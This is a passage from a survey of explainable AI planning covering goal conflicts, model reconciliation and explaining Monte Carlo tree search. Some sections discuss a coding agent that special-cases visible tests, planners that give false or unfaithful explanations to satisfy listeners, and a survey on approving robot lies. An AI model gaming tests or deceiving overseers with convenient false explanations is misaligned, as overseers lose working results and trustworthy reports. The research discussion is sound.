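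1. $T \cup Q$ is $\{\text{shop}, \text{match}, \text{cook}\}$.
2. The conflict $\{\text{cook}, \text{match}\}$ lies inside that set, so it counts.
3. Removing cooking leaves $\{\text{match}\}$.

The answer is that the parent can't cook because cooking conflicts with the match. For "how could I get cooking?", the formula uses corrections:

$$\min\nolimits_{\subseteq} \{R \setminus F : R \text{ is a correction and } R \cap Q = \emptyset\}.$$

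1. The correction $\{\text{cook}\}$ drops out, because it gives up the goal the parent wants.
2. The correction $\{\text{match}\}$ remains.
3. Removing goals that the plan already fails to satisfy changes nothing, so the result is $\{\text{match}\}$.

The answer is that the parent would have to cancel the match.

Both formulas return $\{\text{match}\}$ here, but their answers mean different things. If the parent has time for any two of the three activities but not all three, the only conflict is $\{\text{shop}, \text{match}, \text{cook}\}$. The "why not" formula then returns one set, $\{\text{shop}, \text{match}\}$, and the parent must give up at least one of its members. The "how" formula returns two sets, $\{\text{shop}\}$ and $\{\text{match}\}$, and the parent must choose one set and give up everything in it. A reader who applies the second rule to the first answer would cancel both activities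 when cancelling one is enough.

The "why not" formula can also return nothing, which means that the parent could add the goal without giving up any other listed goal. The plan omits it only because nobody required it. This is similar to the ties in the previous section, where the alternative also had no drawback in terms of the listed goals.

Fouilhé and colleagues also support the questions "what if I insist on this?" and "can I have this?". When no plan meets all the user's requirements, the user can ask "why?" and "how?". They collected the question types in interviews at a manufacturing company whose staff will use a future planning system.

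### Computing the conflicts

Conflicts take a lot of computation to find because the number of possible goal sets doubles with each added goal. Eifler and colleagues' first method searches through these sets and calls a planner on each one it reaches. It can start with all the goals and remove some until the rest are achievable, or start with none and add goals until the set is no longer achievable. Removing goals is faster when large sets are achievable, and adding them is faster when only small sets are. The method reuses what the planner learns about dead ends in later calls.

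Answering one particular question takes less computation. The system makes the goals in the question compulsory and looks for conflicts among the other goals, so it has fewer sets to check.

Most of these planner calls repeat work because they explore the same states with different goals. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to replace them with a single exploration. The first builds a compact representation of every state the planner can reach within the cost bound, then tests each goal set against it. The second searches the states once, records the largest goal sets reached so far, and skips any state from which it can prove no new combination of goals is reachable.

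They tested both on 1,517 tasks from planning competitions, with the cost bound set at 75% of the lowest known cost of achieving all the goals. The best earlier version had found every conflict within 30 minutes on 580 tasks. The new methods did so on 729 and 745, both still fewer than half of the tasks.

Researchers outside planning often use the link between conflicts and corrections. *CAMUS*, a program described in *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017), first computes all the corrections and then derives the conflicts as the minimal hitting sets of those corrections. Its drawback is that it finds no conflicts until it has found every correction.

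To list a set of goals as a conflict, the system has to establish that no plan within the bound satisfies all of them. A conflict is therefore stronger evidence than a failed attempt to build an alternative, which may only mean that the planner ran out of time.

There can still be far too many conflicts to read. Fouilhé and colleagues' full family task has 19 goals, which give 524,288 possible goal sets, and it produced 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. The formulas narrow these down to the ones relevant to the current plan and question, but several may remain, and a person or program then has to select among them or summarise them.

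### Do conflict explanations help people choose?

Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, ran a pilot with six planning researchers who already knew the method. Each goal had a point value, and participants tried to find the plan with the highest total. The three who could ask questions each reached 9 of 14 possible points, in about six rounds on average. Two of the others averaged 8.5 points after ten rounds, and the third gave up early. Six people are too few to establish an effect, but the pilot exposed a gap in the tool. Almost everyone began by requiring an impossible combination of goals, and the tool could not yet explain why no plan existed.

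The main test, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), recruited 100 paid participants online for each of three tasks. Only half could ask why the current plan lacked a property. Everyone had up to 30 minutes to choose which properties to require, receive a plan and revise their choice. The researchers compared the best score each participant had reached so far.

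| Task | Properties | Conflicts | *p*-value after 9 min | After 18 min | After 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parcel delivery | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The *p*-values are for the difference between the two groups' mean scores, and a low value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. People with explanations did better throughout the family task and in the second half of the delivery task. They had no significant advantage in the rover task, even though they rated the explanations about as helpful as in the other two tasks, 6 out of 7 on average. Experience with the tool seems to matter for the rover task, because the advantage was larger among returning participants, but these groups were small and the difference was still not significant.

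The way the researchers selected participants may have inflated the benefit. They excluded people in the explanation group who never asked a question, but did not test the other group's engagement in a comparable way. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier workshop version with 40 people per task, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues removed 11 of 50 people from the explanation group for this reason, but only 2 of 36 from the other group, for not completing the study meaningfully. If people who never ask questions also tend to put in less effort, dropping them would raise the explanation group's average even if the explanations did nothing. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that conflict explanations help people who use them on tasks they can understand, but weaker evidence that adding such explanations to a tool would help everyone who receives it.

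### Templates against a language model

The 2026 study by Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether a conversation works better than fixed wording by giving the 19-goal family task to 131 people recruited online. One group of 65 chose questions from a menu and read answers built from templates. The other 66 could type any question or click on a suggested one.

In the second group's version, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025) translated each question into one of the supported types and identified the goals it mentioned. A conventional program then retrieved the relevant conflicts and corrections, and the language model put them into words. The language model did not determine which goals were compatible.

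Participants had 15 minutes to find the achievable set of goals worth the most points, with a bonus for coming close to the maximum of 27. The software did not have the point values, so it could explain which goals could be achieved together but not which ones to prefer.

| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score (of 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
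| Questions asked per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not significant. People using the language model asked half as many questions as people using the menu, but one typed question could cover many goals. They asked an average of 11.4 questions, which triggered an average of 41.7 lookups. A frequent suggestion was to ask whether any other goal could be added to the current ones, which checks every remaining goal at once. The menu requires a separate question for each of those checks.

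Participants did rate the language model significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. Perceived help therefore differed from actual performance, as it had in the rover task.

Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversational explanations help people more when they engage with them. But participants chose how much to ask, so more motivated people may have both asked more and planned better. The study had no group without explanations, because the 2022 study had already made that comparison. It therefore measures only how much a language model adds to conflict explanations, and on this one task it added almost nothing to people's scores.

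### What a summary leaves out

Chakraborti and colleagues class plan properties as a form of abstraction, which simplifies the decision by leaving out detail. Users can see only the differences between plans that the chosen properties capture. Two plans that satisfy the same listed properties look identical, even if one has a serious defect that nobody thought to list.

In the coding example, suppose the list includes "passes the visible tests" and "changes only one file", but not "works on inputs outside the tests". Step A's special case and step B's real repair could then have the same listed properties. An overseer who asked what they would give up by choosing B might correctly learn that they would give up nothing, but would have no reason to prefer B.

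Eifler and colleagues take the list of properties as given. A richer list helps. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) points out that grouping plans by the goals they achieve hides the order in which the goals are achieved, which may matter to someone planning a series of visits. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues added properties about time and order, such as "deliver parcel 0 before parcel 1", but these are harder to analyse. On a set of enlarged problems, their method coped reasonably well with four or five such properties. With ten, it solved none in three of the four domains. Someone still has to think of each property, and the researchers leave automating this to future work.

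A yes-or-no property also leaves out how narrowly an alternative failed. The three parcels can't all be delivered with 13 units of fuel but can be with 16, and the conflict at 13 doesn't show whether slightly more fuel would have been enough. Comparing two plans does measure the difference, such as the 42 extra time units needed when using one truck. Eifler and Hoffmann suggest combining the two approaches.

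Putting conflicts into words can also introduce errors. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the language model's question translations by hand and found 91 correct. They did not measure whether its answers were correct, which they considered difficult for summarised explanations and beyond the paper's scope. They instructed the model to use only the conflicts and corrections supplied, but did not test how well it did so. Participants could see how the system had interpreted a question but not the underlying conflicts, so they could not check the reply against them.

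Even the researchers' own examples contain such mistakes. In a lift-scheduling task with four passengers, Eifler and colleagues explain why the plan leaves out passenger p3 with "Because then I can't transport anybody else". According to the conflicts they list, this is true of p2, but the lift could carry p3 with either p0 or p1, though not both. In the pilot's delivery task, Eifler and Hoffmann summarise one answer as saying that if the blue truck visits the cafe, either package 3 goes undelivered or packages 2 and 3 travel in different trucks. The summary omits a fourth goal in the underlying conflict, delivering package 4 to the packing station. A user willing to give up that delivery could have the other three.

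Readers can also misunderstand a correct list. Three participants in the workshop version were unsure whether satisfying one property in a conflict ruled out one of the others or all of them. It rules out satisfying all the others together, so giving up any one of them resolves that conflict.

Finally, a list of conflicting goals doesn't explain why they conflict. One participant wanted to know why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping, and the tool could only have listed the incompatible goals. Such a list is also little use to someone who has misunderstood the rules that produce the conflicts. Among participants who weren't given explanations, the most common request, made by 13 of them, was to clarify what the task allowed, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, or whether a guitar could stay at the music lesson.

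## Explanation as model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that a plan puzzles people because their model of the task (its facts, rules, goal and costs) differs from the planner's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that make the planner's plan the best one in that model too.

One example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may topple over. If its plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down, the tuck seems unnecessary to someone who doesn't know this. A single correction to that person's understanding, that moving requires a tucked arm, explains the step.

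### A route with two differences

In an invented example, a robot must cross a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old floor plan.

| Route | Robot's map | Commander's map |
|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | Blocked by rubble | 4 minutes |
| Main hall | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Right corridor | Blocked by rubble | 9 minutes |

The robot takes the main hall, which looks three minutes slower than the best route on the commander's map. The robot's map differs from the commander's in two places, but the commander needs to learn about only one of them to understand the choice. Once they know that rubble blocks the left corridor, the hall becomes the fastest route on their map. Learning only about the right corridor would still leave the left one looking best, and the commander would have rejected the right corridor anyway because they think it takes 9 minutes.

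In the formal version, $M^R$ is the planner's model and $M^H$ is the listener's. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, or infinity if the plan doesn't work there, and $C^*_M$ is the lowest cost of any plan in $M$. The planner's plan $\pi^*$ must be optimal in its own model, so $C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}$. Each correction adds one fact from the planner's model or deletes one that the planner's model lacks. Together the corrections turn $M^H$ into $\widehat{M}$, and the explanation is complete if

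$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}.$$

Before the explanation, the route through the hall has a cost of 7 and the commander's best route has a cost of 4. Once the commander knows about the left corridor, both costs are 7.

The shortest set of corrections that meets this condition is a minimally complete explanation. In the example, it contains only the correction about the left corridor. A model patch explanation lists every difference between the two maps, so it also includes the right corridor. Chakraborti and colleagues also consider a plan patch explanation, which covers only differences about the actions in the plan. Here it would be empty, because the two maps agree about the hall. To explain why an alternative lost, the planner often has to correct facts about that alternative.

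A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the listener learns more. Suppose the building also has a service tunnel that would take 5 minutes if it were usable. The commander thinks its gate is locked and the tunnel behind it is dry, but the gate is open and the tunnel is flooded. After hearing about the left corridor, the commander accepts the plan to use the hall. If they later find out that the gate is open but still think the tunnel is dry, the tunnel looks faster and the plan is puzzling again.

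A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the shortest set of corrections after which the plan stays optimal, whatever else the listener learns from the planner's model. Here it has two corrections, the rubble in the left corridor and the flood in the tunnel, while the full patch has four.

The difference between the two matters when a planner may have missed something. Suppose the robot's map correctly shows an open gate and a dry tunnel, but its search overlooked that route. "Rubble blocks the left corridor" is true, and it makes the hall look optimal to the commander, although the tunnel would save two minutes. The 2017 definition excludes this case by requiring a plan that is optimal in the planner's model, but many planners cannot guarantee one. A suboptimal plan has no monotonic explanation, because it would have to remain optimal after the listener learned the planner's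 entire model.

### Searching over models

Chakraborti and colleagues find a minimally complete explanation by using $A^*$ to search over versions of the listener's model instead of states of the world.

1. The search starts from the listener's model.
2. It applies single corrections, each of which produces a new model.
3. For each model it examines, it computes the cost of the best plan. If the planner's plan costs no more, the search returns the corrections made so far.
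4. Otherwise it adds further corrections, always trying smaller sets before larger ones.

To save time, it first tries corrections that concern actions in the planner's plan or in the plan the listener would expect.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from the planner's model and looks for the largest set of facts the listener can safely remain wrong about. The explanation covers the rest. If a set of mistakes makes the plan look bad, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. With ten differences there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible models, and on four block-stacking problems the search expanded between 32 and 128 of them.

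Some tasks allow much shorter explanations than others. In the block-stacking tests, two or three of the ten differences were enough for a complete explanation, and three to five for a monotonic one. In a rover task, one or two of ten were enough for either. In a delivery task with five differences, both kinds needed four or five, so the search shortened the explanation by at most one difference.

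The search is slow because it must solve a planning task to optimality for each model it tests. With three differences, the block-stacking problems took between 2 and 19 seconds, and with ten they took between 48 seconds and nearly two hours. A faster version replaces the optimality test with simpler checks, for example that the plan works and that every action in it serves some purpose. On two delivery problems it returned three corrections when the shortest complete explanation had five, so the listener could still have found a plan that seemed better. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) instead uses the hitting sets that link conflicts to corrections to find shortest explanations.

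*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations need optimal plans, and notes that optimal planning is undecidable for systems with continuous change. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe a less demanding standard, in which the listener names the foils and the corrections only have to make the plan no more costly than those foils. Under this standard, a commander who asks "why not the right corridor?" needs no correction, because their own map already shows that that corridor is slower than the hall.

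### Tests with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the theory in a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, using building maps much like the one above. In the first study, 22 students played the robot, and each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. Twelve of the students had no limit on length, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The researchers told the other ten to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. The first group perhaps explained more because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

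The students agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many also wrote comments, and some compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw 12 maps, each with a robot's plan, and judged whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they requested an explanation. Those who asked for explanations usually judged correctly. They could also tell when a partial explanation showed only that the plan worked, not that it was optimal. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

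This is good evidence that people can use map corrections to evaluate a plan. However, the study had no comparison group that judged the same plans without explanations, and participants never received a false correction. We can therefore learn little from the increase in trust about whether they would have noticed one.

About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the plan was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to scoring that rewarded caution and to the effort of checking a plan. The theory assumes that anyone with the right model can work out the best plan, which is unrealistic for large tasks. In a 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish this problem from model reconciliation and call the remedy "inference reconciliation", in which the planner helps the listener with the reasoning, for example by answering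 questions about alternatives or simplifying the task.

A robot can avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan the person already expects, but that plan can have a higher cost. In the second study, the robot's optimal plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections on average. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that needed no corrections had a cost of 16.

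### If the planner doesn't know the listener's model

The 2017 method requires the listener's model, which planners rarely have. Sreedharan and colleagues' book describes several ways to explain a plan with incomplete information about that model. If the uncertainty is limited to specific facts, the planner can consider every model the listener might have. Four uncertain facts, for instance, give 16 possible models. A *conformant* explanation is a single set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in all of them. The same method can be used for an audience whose members have different models.

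The planner needs to test only two of the 16 models. It checks that the plan works in the most restrictive model, where every doubtful requirement applies, and is optimal in the most permissive one, where none does. A plan that works in the most restrictive model works in all of them. Any rival that works in one of the models also works in the most permissive one, so if no rival beats the plan there, none beats it in the other models.

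The drawback is that the planner may tell people what they already know. With a *conditional* explanation, the robot first asks what the person knows. If the commander already knows about the rubble in the left corridor, the robot has nothing to explain. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) also uses dialogue when the robot does not know the human's model.

A planner can explain its plan without a model of the listener. Researchers collect people's reactions to plan steps and train a program to predict whether a step will make sense to someone who has received certain information. The planner then looks for the least burdensome set of messages that should make every step acceptable. The 2020 survey warns that such explanations may satisfy users without being true. In the book's version, every message is a true statement about the planner's model, but the planner still chooses messages for their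 predicted effect, and people may be satisfied before they have learned enough to tell whether the plan is best.

### If the planner's model is unreadable

Reconciliation also assumes that both models consist of discrete facts and rules. Many systems use a neural network or a simulator, whose contents a user can't interpret. (It is harder to say what would count as a language model's "model" of a task.) In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) build a small set of readable rules for the particular decision being explained. The user supplies concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and a trained classifier detects each one in the system's internal states.

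They illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent jumps over a skull to reach a key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why it doesn't simply walk left. The simulator shows that walking left fails, and the system finds a reason as follows:

1. It lists the user's concepts that were absent when the action failed, including "no skull on the left".
2. It samples nearby states in which walking left works.
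3. It crosses off every concept that was absent in any of those states, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. It reports one of the remaining concepts as the missing condition.

If no concept remains, the system reports that the user's vocabulary cannot explain the failure. If a foil works but has a higher cost, the system looks for a minimum cost instead. For example, attacking the skull has a cost of at least 500 when the skull is on the left.

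The answer depends on which states the system samples, since a concept may remain on the list only because no sampled state ruled it out. The method therefore calculates a confidence level for each explanation and withholds those below a threshold. The rules also hold only near the plan and the foil. Even an accurate rule describes what would have happened, not how the agent decided. The 2024 book acknowledges that one could call such reconstructions a form of lie, since the agent never explicitly used the communicated model to decide.

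### If the planner is wrong, or misleads

In the original method, only the listener's model changes. Suppose the left corridor is clear, but the robot's sensors mistook a shadow there for rubble. The robot reports that the corridor is blocked, the commander changes a map that was accurate, and they agree on a route that takes three minutes longer than necessary. The explanation still meets the formal condition, which requires agreement with the planner's model but not with the actual building.

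In the 2017 paper, the listener can dispute a correction and have the robot's model changed instead. This is an advantage because it narrows a disagreement about a whole plan to one fact, which the commander may be able to check.

Model reconciliation helps less when the disagreement is about what counts as a good result. In the coding example, the overseer wants a repair that works on every input, while the agent scores repairs by the visible tests. If the overseer adopted the agent's standard, step A would look best to them too, and they would lose their reason to object. People may also have different preferences. Krarup and colleagues, whose rival approach adds the user's constraints to the task, cite an argument that questions about mission plans often come from such differences.

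The planner may also offer a correction that contradicts its own model. If the robot said that the left corridor was open but took 10 minutes, the hall would look optimal to the commander, exactly as it does after the true correction. Both corrections pass the test for a complete explanation, so excluding the false one requires a separate rule that every correction must agree with the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a planner without this rule could deceive people.

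Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, show why a designer might be tempted to drop the rule that explanations must be true. In their example, a rescuer takes a roundabout path after an earthquake because rubble blocks several places. A truthful explanation must report every blockage, but a single false report that a certain door is blocked would satisfy the teammate just as well. According to the 2024 book, finding a lie may take more computation, because the planner must search a much larger set of possible corrections. This is only limited reassurance, because the lie can still be shorter than the truth.

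Chakraborti and Kambhampati surveyed 147 people online about such cases. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and a third imagined misleading a robot. Participants were fairly receptive to the false explanation, and about 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of it. When told that the teammate would probably find out, participants no longer approved, except where the teammate was a robot. Because the scenarios were imagined, the survey did not test how people react when a machine has actually misled them.

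The survey also asked about an explanation that was true but had played no part in the decision, namely that the upper map has no connection between its left and right blocks. Among respondents with a human teammate, only 15% objected to this explanation and more than half approved. Approval was higher when a robot gave it. Few people may therefore object to an unfaithful explanation, even when they know it is unfaithful.

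In a recent test of language models, an explanation could also succeed without being true. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gave 13 models pairs of statements that a judge model considered contradictory, and asked them to write an explanation that made the second statement follow from the first. An explanation succeeded if the judge then found that the second statement did follow, even if the explanation relied on an invented fact.

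### Correcting both sides with language models

Newer systems use language models to find mismatches between the person's and the system's models through ordinary conversation, and let either side correct the other. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that neither the person nor the robot knows the whole task. The person can interrupt at any time, and the robot asks for clarification when the person does something unexpected. A language model then identifies which facts each side is missing. The system adds the robot's missing facts to its planning model, and the robot tells the person theirs and asks the person to repeat them back.

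The process ends when each side can predict the other's behaviour closely enough:

$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H) < \epsilon.$$

Here $\pi^R$ is the robot's behaviour and $\pi^{H(R)}$ is the person's prediction of it, while $\pi^H$ is the person's behaviour and $\pi^{R(H)}$ is the robot's prediction of it. $d$ measures how far each prediction is from the behaviour. The person and the robot can also meet this condition if they share the same mistake. Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment in which people and a robot prepare a dinner party, but report no results. Both sides would start with correct but incomplete information, so the experiment would not test what happens when one of them is wrong.

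Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a working system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. A user might ask why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model matches the user's words to the robot's own records. It checks whether the robot knows that kind of object, has located one and can perform the action, and whether every requirement is met. It then reports the mismatch. If the user replies "But the microwave is open!", the system changes the robot's record.

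Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of unmet requirements. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a glossary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. The system's suggestions for fixing a problem were right 78% of the time. The same language model did considerably worse on all three tests when it had only the camera image and the question, so the explanations depended on the robot's records. The scores average ratings by one of the researchers and by the language model itself, which agreed closely. The researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

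The system can also accept a false correction from the user, because when a requirement is unmet, it overwrites the robot's record with what the user says without checking it against the camera. It explains only why an individual action is unavailable, not why the robot chose one plan over another. Besch and colleagues leave explanations of why a longer plan is optimal to future work.

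## Explaining a search that works by sampling

The planning methods covered so far work from a description of the task, and their firmest answers depend on proof that a plan is the best one or that an alternative is impossible. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) usually proves neither. It estimates how good each option is by simulating a sample of possible futures, and it is designed to draw most of the sample from options that look good early. Game programs and route planners use it, as does RAP, Hao and colleagues' system for searching over a language model's reasoning steps.

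Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, point out that two runs of the same program on the same problem can build different trees and reach different decisions. A description of the task therefore can't fully explain why one run rejected an option, and the explanation has to draw on the tree that run built.

### Four phases and a formula

MCTS repeats four phases until its budget runs out:

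1. **Selection.** From the current state, the program follows the tree downward, taking the action with the highest selection score at each state, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds one or more new states there.
3. **Simulation.** It runs a rollout from a new state to an end point, often with random actions, and notes the reward.
4. **Backpropagation.** It updates the visit count and average reward of every action on the path it followed.

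After sampling, the search usually takes the action with the most visits. Programs modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, replace the rollout with a neural network's estimate of the new state's value.

A common selection score, which *Unveiling Interesting Insights* (2025) sets out, is

$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search tried the action there. The first term favours actions with a high average reward, and the second favours actions the search has rarely tried. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them.

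Suppose the coding agent from the running example used this score instead of giving every step 16 rollouts. It compares only A and B, with $C = 0.5$ and a budget of 10 rollouts. A's first rollout passes the visible tests and B's first one fails, which happens to B about a quarter of the time. A then keeps getting the next rollout, and passes 7 of 9 in all. The scores are now

$$A:\ \tfrac{7}{9} + 0.5\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 10}{9}} \approx 1.03, \qquad B:\ \tfrac{0}{1} + 0.5\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 10}{1}} \approx 0.76.$$

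The agent stops after 10 rollouts and chooses A, which has nine visits to B's one. An eleventh rollout would also have gone to A. If A had kept passing at the same rate, B would not have been tried again until about the 36th rollout.

### What a low visit count means

Now suppose the agent compares A with C in a longer search of 1,000 rollouts. C gets 8 rollouts and passes 3, while A gets the other 992 and passes 81%. C gets less than 1% of the visits, compared with B's 10% in the shorter search. Yet C is the step that the agent examines. A step as good as A would pass three or fewer of eight rollouts less than 1% of the time, but it would fail a single rollout, as B did, about a fifth of the time.

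A low visit count can mean that the search examined an alternative and found it poor, or that it barely examined it. The selection formula produces both cases because it gives fewer visits to whatever looks poor so far. A chart of the tree would naturally show shares of visits, which don't distinguish between the two.

Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, print a tree from an automated-driving task with seven possible actions. Of 100 visits, 80 went to keeping the same speed and lane. Braking hard got 6, the other speed changes got between 3 and 5, and moving right got 2. The estimated value of moving right is −4.27, against 7.02 for the chosen action, but that estimate comes from only two visits. Moving left does not appear in the tree, which doesn't show whether the move was illegal or just never tried.

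A few visits can also be enough to prove that a position is won or lost, and some versions of MCTS record such proofs. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives a Connect Four example in which one rejected move has only five visits and a slightly favourable average score, but the search had proved that it loses. An explainer that looked only at the visit count and the average would wrongly describe the evidence as thin and the move as decent.

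### Reading reasons off the tree

*Explainable Search*, by Baier and Kaisers, sets out a research programme for explaining such decisions. In one example, a chess student asks why a program suggests such a timid move when the student could capture the enemy queen. The exchange that follows the capture is so obviously bad that the program, guided by its chess knowledge, never spent time on it. The search tree therefore does not contain the branch that holds the best reason for rejecting the capture.

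They propose running the missing search and comparing the results. If this shows that the student was right, as it may, the program should change its advice. The original form of model reconciliation requires the planner's plan to be optimal, but their approach assumes that either side may be mistaken. They also caution against judging the first search by hindsight, since ignoring the capture may have been the best use of a limited search budget.

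*Towards Explainable MCTS*, by Baier and Kaisers, presents tools for two board games. The tools cut the tree down to a few relevant futures and summarise what lies under each one, for example how often the simulated games ended with the opponent winning on a certain square. A "why not" command compares the recommended move with one that the user names. A "think about" command makes the program search the named move further and report whether its recommendation changes. Baier and Kaisers added this command because a rival to the named move may simply have been luckier in its first few samples. The tools also use confidence intervals, which let the program describe one alternative as possibly equal to the best move and another as definitely worse. Baier and Kaisers did not test the tools on users.

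Bustin and Goldman instead measure the shape of the tree. They treat the visit counts at each state as probabilities and calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the visits spread out:

$$H(T) = H(X_0) + \sum_j \Pr(X_0 = x_j)\, H(T_j).$$

$X_0$ is the first action, and $T_j$ is the part of the tree below action $x_j$. At the first decision in the driving example, the entropy is about 1.1 bits, whereas six equally visited actions would give 2.6. One proposal is to turn comparisons of this measure into sentences. For example, if the chosen action leads to a thinner subtree than the alternatives, the system would report that it is more confident about its later choices after this action.

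This measure has the same ambiguity as the visit count. A subtree can have low entropy because the search has converged on one continuation or because it has barely explored the subtree. All five rejected actions in the driving tree have an entropy of zero, and three of them have three visits or fewer. Bustin and Goldman also use the entropy to shrink the tree, removing whole subtrees while losing little information. Rarely visited branches have little weight in the formula, so the reduced tree may omit the alternative a user wants to ask about.

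Kowalski and colleagues get more information from enhancements, the extra bookkeeping that programmers add to make MCTS play better. Some enhancements record how well a move does on average wherever it occurs, or as a reply to a particular move. These records can reveal the actual basis of a decision. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the program's explanation includes the fact that another move had an estimated chance of winning 0.02 percentage points higher but was rejected because it had fewer visits. This explanation is faithful, but it gives the user no reason to think the other move was worse.

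In an example from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the explainer ignores sample size. The program ran 4,671 iterations over 221 possible moves, and 1,111 of those iterations went to the move it chose. One rejected move had five visits, with a score equivalent to one win and four losses. Yet the generated text calls 84 of the alternatives "highly likely a defeat" without mentioning any visit counts.

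It also errs in the other direction. It gives the chosen move a 54.91% chance of winning and says that another move, M14, is better by 45.09 points, which puts M14's estimated chance at 100%. Since the text describes the position as balanced, M14 probably won all of the few rollouts it was given. The text attributes M14's rejection to a slightly worse score on one of the extra records, but a reader mainly needed to know how little the search had tried it.

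Because MCTS can overlook a crucial move, Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026), in *M2-PALE*, added a shallow search of every possible move to its rollouts. To explain the resulting player, they recorded 100 games of a small version of checkers, extracted flow charts of its typical behaviour and asked GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to answer questions from them, including why the player dismissed an alternative. The game logs, however, contain only the moves the player made, so an answer based on them can describe the player's habits but not what the search found when it tried the alternative.

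### Checking the tree with logic

An, Baier and colleagues, in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built an explainer for dispatchers who assign passengers to shared vehicles. Computation tree logic is a formal language for conditions on branching futures. The operator A means "on every path", E means "on at least one path", G means "at every state from now on" and F means "at some later state". For example,

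$$AG\,(t_{est} \le t_d + t_a)$$

requires the estimated time to stay within the requested drop-off time $t_d$ plus an allowance $t_a$, in every future.

A dispatcher might ask why the passenger was not assigned to a closer vehicle. The explainer works as follows:

1. The dispatcher fills in a template that names the passenger and the other vehicle.
2. The explainer converts the question into formulas about capacity, pick-up time and drop-off time.
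3. It checks the states in the tree against the hard constraints, such as the number of seats. If it finds no violation, it checks the timing formulas.
4. It counts the violations, measures their size and inserts the results into a prepared text.

One such text reports an average delay of 23 minutes, ranging from 19 to 27, and says that the vehicle misses the desired time in about 10% of cases.

The formulas are less strict than they look because AG, which normally covers every possible future, here covers only the futures in the tree. An alternative therefore passes more easily the less the search explored it. The explainer also calculates its percentages over only the states that the search expanded, and the search expands promising branches most, so a rate of 10% is not the probability that the passenger will be late.

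An and colleagues handle branches that have few samples with a third type of question, "Can you tell me more about this alternative?", which restarts the search from that branch. However, the dispatcher has to know to ask it.

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the templates with a language model. The model sorts a freely worded question about a decision into one of 26 types and writes the matching logical expression. Ordinary code evaluates the expression on the tree, and a language model puts the result into words. Fouilhé and colleagues divided the work in the same way for conflicts between goals. Depending on the type, a question may need a fact from a single state, an average over many states, or a logical comparison of two branches.

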